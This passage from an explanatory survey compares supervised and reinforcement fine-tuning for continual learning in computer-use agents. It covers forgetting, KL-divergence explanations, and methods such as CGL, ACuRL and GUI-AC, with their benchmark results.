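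SFT's early lead over GRPO had shrunk to 0.3 points by the end of each group, but its losses in accuracy lasted. Accuracy on shopping apps fell from 79.8% to 70.5% with SFT and only to 79.6% with GRPO. Small differences per step also add up over a task. By the end, the SFT model got every step right in 23.5% of tasks, compared with 36.8% for the GRPO model.

Most of GRPO's advantage over SFT didn't depend on having a reward. Adding GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model to SFT closed about 85% of the gap in final accuracy. When all the data was available at once, SFT beat GRPO by a point. A developer who keeps old demonstrations can therefore avoid much of the forgetting by retraining on everything, though this takes more compute.

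Yao and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for plain SFT than for GRPO. That difference alone could make a model learn faster and forget more, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method. They also don't report accuracy on groups the model hadn't trained on yet, which would have measured transfer to new apps directly.

### What phone training does to web clicks

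Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, do report scores on platforms that come later in the sequence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate described elements on phones, then on desktops, then on the web. These are its ScreenSpot scores on web pages when it had trained only on phones:

| Training on phones | Web text | Web icons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| SFT, SeeClick method | 20.4% | 25.7% |
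| SFT, GUI-Actor method | 32.2% | 63.1% |
| Reinforcement, SE-GUI rewards | 73.9% | 55.1% |
| Reinforcement, GUI-G² rewards | 72.6% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement, GUI-AiF rewards | 81.6% | 65.1% |

Four of the five methods made the model worse on the web. On text, reinforcement fine-tuning did far less damage than SFT, but on icons one of the SFT methods beat two of the reinforcement methods. The team's own method, in the last row, adds a reward for spreading guesses over different positions and regions. It roughly preserved the model's original ability without adding much to it.

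UI-R1's 25-point gain on web text after phone training would also shrink to about 4 points if measured from 80.9%.

The table compares whole published methods, so the differences can't all come from the choice between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. In a second sequence, which moved from ordinary to high-resolution screens, the SeeClick and GUI-G² methods both finished at 16.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, barely above the starting model's 16.1%.

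### Why reinforcement forgets less

The leading explanation comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. Many different policies (ways of choosing actions) can solve a new task, and they argue that training on a model's own attempts tends to reach one close to where the model started. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

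Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting model's probability of action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the trained model becomes less likely to take actions the starting model often took.

Suppose an agent saves documents with Ctrl+S 80% of the time and by clicking the disk icon 20% of the time, and both work in a new program. Every attempt succeeds, so GRPO changes nothing and the divergence stays at 0. SFT on demonstrations that always click the icon might raise clicking to 90%, which gives a divergence of $0.8\ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. This large change has no benefit, because both agents save the document every time.

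If Ctrl+S doesn't work in the new program, an agent that saves successfully 90% of the time must click the icon 90% of the time. Its behavior has then moved by 1.36, whichever method trained it. Reinforcement therefore keeps the agent closer to its old behavior only if some of its old habits still work in the new interface.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a simplified setting with pass-or-fail rewards. In that setting, policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. When the model can represent any policy, the closest one is the old policy with the failed actions removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. The distance, now measured from the new policy to the old one, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the starting success rate. Even the closest solution can therefore be far away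 in very unfamiliar software, since the distance is 0.22 for an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time and 3.9 for one that succeeds 2% of the time.

### How well the explanation holds up

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation, but they didn't test a screen agent. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new and old abilities, which deals with the learning-rate problem in *CGL*. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities, even without an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model.

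In a toy task, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with a digit, and any odd digit was correct for an odd one and any even digit for an even one. KL divergence on this task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

Two further results suggest that forgetting depends on the training data rather than the algorithm. In the toy task, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the closest correct policy. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers gave a trade-off similar to GRPO's, while an offline method that also penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT. Penalising wrong answers therefore doesn't seem to be what protects old abilities, which is encouraging for rejection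 fine-tuning.

Later work supports the general pattern more than the precise law. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO caused less drift and less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT caused less forgetting when its data came from reinforcement learning. But the correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task.

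In the theoretical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behaviour completely, while mixing in old data preserves it in proportion to that data's share of the mix. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour when its target explicitly includes that behaviour, but a reward that covers only the new program doesn't guarantee this.

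A model trained with GRPO can also forget what it has just learned. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during ordinary GRPO runs and found that replaying earlier successes left the model able to solve more of those problems.

For screen agents, the most direct support comes from *CGL*, where a drift penalty cut SFT's forgetting from about 6 points to 1. Removing the drift penalty from Liu and colleagues' reinforcement method also lowered its final ScreenSpot average from 81.7% to 77.1%.

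### An agent that writes its own practice tasks

Recorded demonstrations rarely exist for a program that has just appeared. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, avoid them with a method called ACuRL:

1. The agent explores the program freely. It also looks through documents, slides or emails that the team collected from the web.
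2. GPT-5 reads the records of this exploration and writes 256 practice tasks.
3. The agent trains on them with a version of GRPO for 75 updates, then attempts each task eight times as a test.
4. GPT-5 writes a new set. It makes tasks harder if the agent succeeded more than 70% of the time, splits them into smaller ones if it succeeded less than 30% of the time, and varies the rest.

A separate judge, built from other models, grades the agent's attempts. It lists the requirements of each task, compares the program's state before and after the attempt, and must cite screenshots and actions as evidence. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.7% of 288 attempts.

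The team trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in six programs. Celestia is an astronomy program and KAlgebra a maths one. After three rounds in a single program, scores had changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Practised in | UI-TARS, same program | UI-TARS, average of other five | Qwen, same program | Qwen, average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | +9.6 | +3.4 | +12.2 | +5.3 |
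| Calc (spreadsheets) | +2.5 | +1.4 | +8.9 | +5.4 |
| Writer (documents) | +6.8 | +3.2 | +11.2 | +5.7 |
| Thunderbird (email) | +22.3 | +2.2 | +28.9 | +2.4 |
| KAlgebra | +17.2 | +2.0 | +17.2 | +4.7 |
| Celestia | +7.0 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +2.0 |

Practice in one program improved the average score in the others every time. This is a better result than Du and colleagues got from outcome rewards on a fixed set of desktop tasks. But about half of the improvement in the other programs comes from Thunderbird, which has only 15 test tasks. Without it, the average gain is about 2 points for UI-TARS and 2.5 for Qwen.

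Training on new tasks seems to matter a lot. When UI-TARS continued training on the first set of Impress tasks, its score peaked at 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%, compared with 40.7% for the full method. New tasks that were not adapted to the agent's progress gave 36.4%. Overfitting to a fixed set of tasks may also help explain why Du and colleagues saw no gain on held-out tasks.

The team also trained agents in several programs in a row. After training in Impress and then four more programs, Qwen still scored 37.3% on Impress, close to the 39.2% it had reached at first. UI-TARS's Impress score fell from 40.7% to 33.9% after it trained in KAlgebra and Calc, losing most of its original gain, and its Calc score ended at 6.6%, where it had begun. Xue and colleagues describe the method as free of catastrophic forgetting, which fits Qwen's results better than UI-TARS's. Xi and colleagues' text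 agents had also kept most of what they learned when trained on a second environment.

### Software updates, Windows and smaller screens

Xue and colleagues tested changes to only one familiar program, LibreOffice Calc. They tried the latest version, an old version with a very different interface, Windows instead of Linux, and a lower screen resolution. These changes cut the success rate by up to 51% in relative terms. Three rounds of practice under the new conditions then raised it by up to 145%.

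The percentages make the gains look larger than they are. The untrained agents scored only 6.5% and 15.3% on the main Calc test, so more than doubling a reduced score could mean a gain of just a few points. Because the agents also practised in the changed version before the test, the results show that an agent can adapt to an update with more training, but not that earlier training prepared it for one.

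These experiments include no imitation baseline. The nearest comparison is with SEAgent, which uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning. ACuRL beat it by 12.6 points on Impress and 9.0 on Celestia, tied on Writer and trailed by a point on KAlgebra. Since both systems use reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't show whether SFT on a few hundred demonstrations would have adapted the agents faster or hurt their performance more on other interfaces.

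The team attributes the good retention partly to sparse updates, which noticeably changed only about 20% of the agent's parameters. This explanation may be wrong, because Shenfeld and colleagues traced similar sparsity to a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

### When staying close gets in the way

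Staying close to the starting model helps when most of its behaviour still works. If an update moves "Sort" to another menu, the agent should keep reading labels, opening menus and checking results, and change only where it looks for the command. Staying close hurts when the program needs something the agent almost never tries. The agent may have to learn that behaviour from a teacher, as with switching interfaces.

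GRPO may learn little from a lucky success because, as Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-AC*, its clip limits relative changes in probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, the update stops rewarding further increases once a token has gone from 1% to 1.2%, whereas a token at 60% can reach 72%. Their method loosens the limit for unlikely but correct clicks when most attempts fail. If one attempt in four succeeds, the 1% token can reach 1.65%. The method also increases the penalty for confident mistakes, such as clicking where a button used to be. On the phone, desktop and web sequence, the method raised the final ScreenSpot average from 81.7% to 84.0%.

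Even with a looser clip, the agent still needs at least one success, so ACuRL splits hard tasks into pieces the agent can sometimes manage. This worked well in KAlgebra, where both agents started at around 10% and ended near 27%, but UI-TARS barely improved in Calc. Of the most extensively trained agent's failures, 37% came from not knowing the program or planning badly, and 12% from clicking the wrong place.

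*CGL* uses demonstrations instead, but only when none of the model's eight responses earns full reward. The model then takes an SFT step on the recorded action. The weight on SFT rises at the start of each new group and falls as the model becomes more certain of its choices.

The method also removes any part of the SFT update that would undo GRPO's. Suppose a model had two parameters, and GRPO's update was (0, 1) while SFT's was (2, −1). The second components have opposite signs, so the method changes the SFT update to (2, 0), which still lets the model learn from the demonstration.

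Combining SFT and GRPO with adaptive weighting gave a final accuracy of 82.3% on the seven groups, compared with 81.5% for GRPO alone and 76.9% for SFT alone. On average, the combination lost almost no accuracy on earlier groups. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points in three orders of the groups. Mixing the two losses with a fixed weight gave 81.6% to 81.9%, so the adaptive weighting added less than a point.

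*CGL* needs someone to supply a recorded action for every step the agent can't work out. ACuRL needs no recordings, but its three rounds of practice take 28,800 attempts for each new program, at 128 attempts per update.
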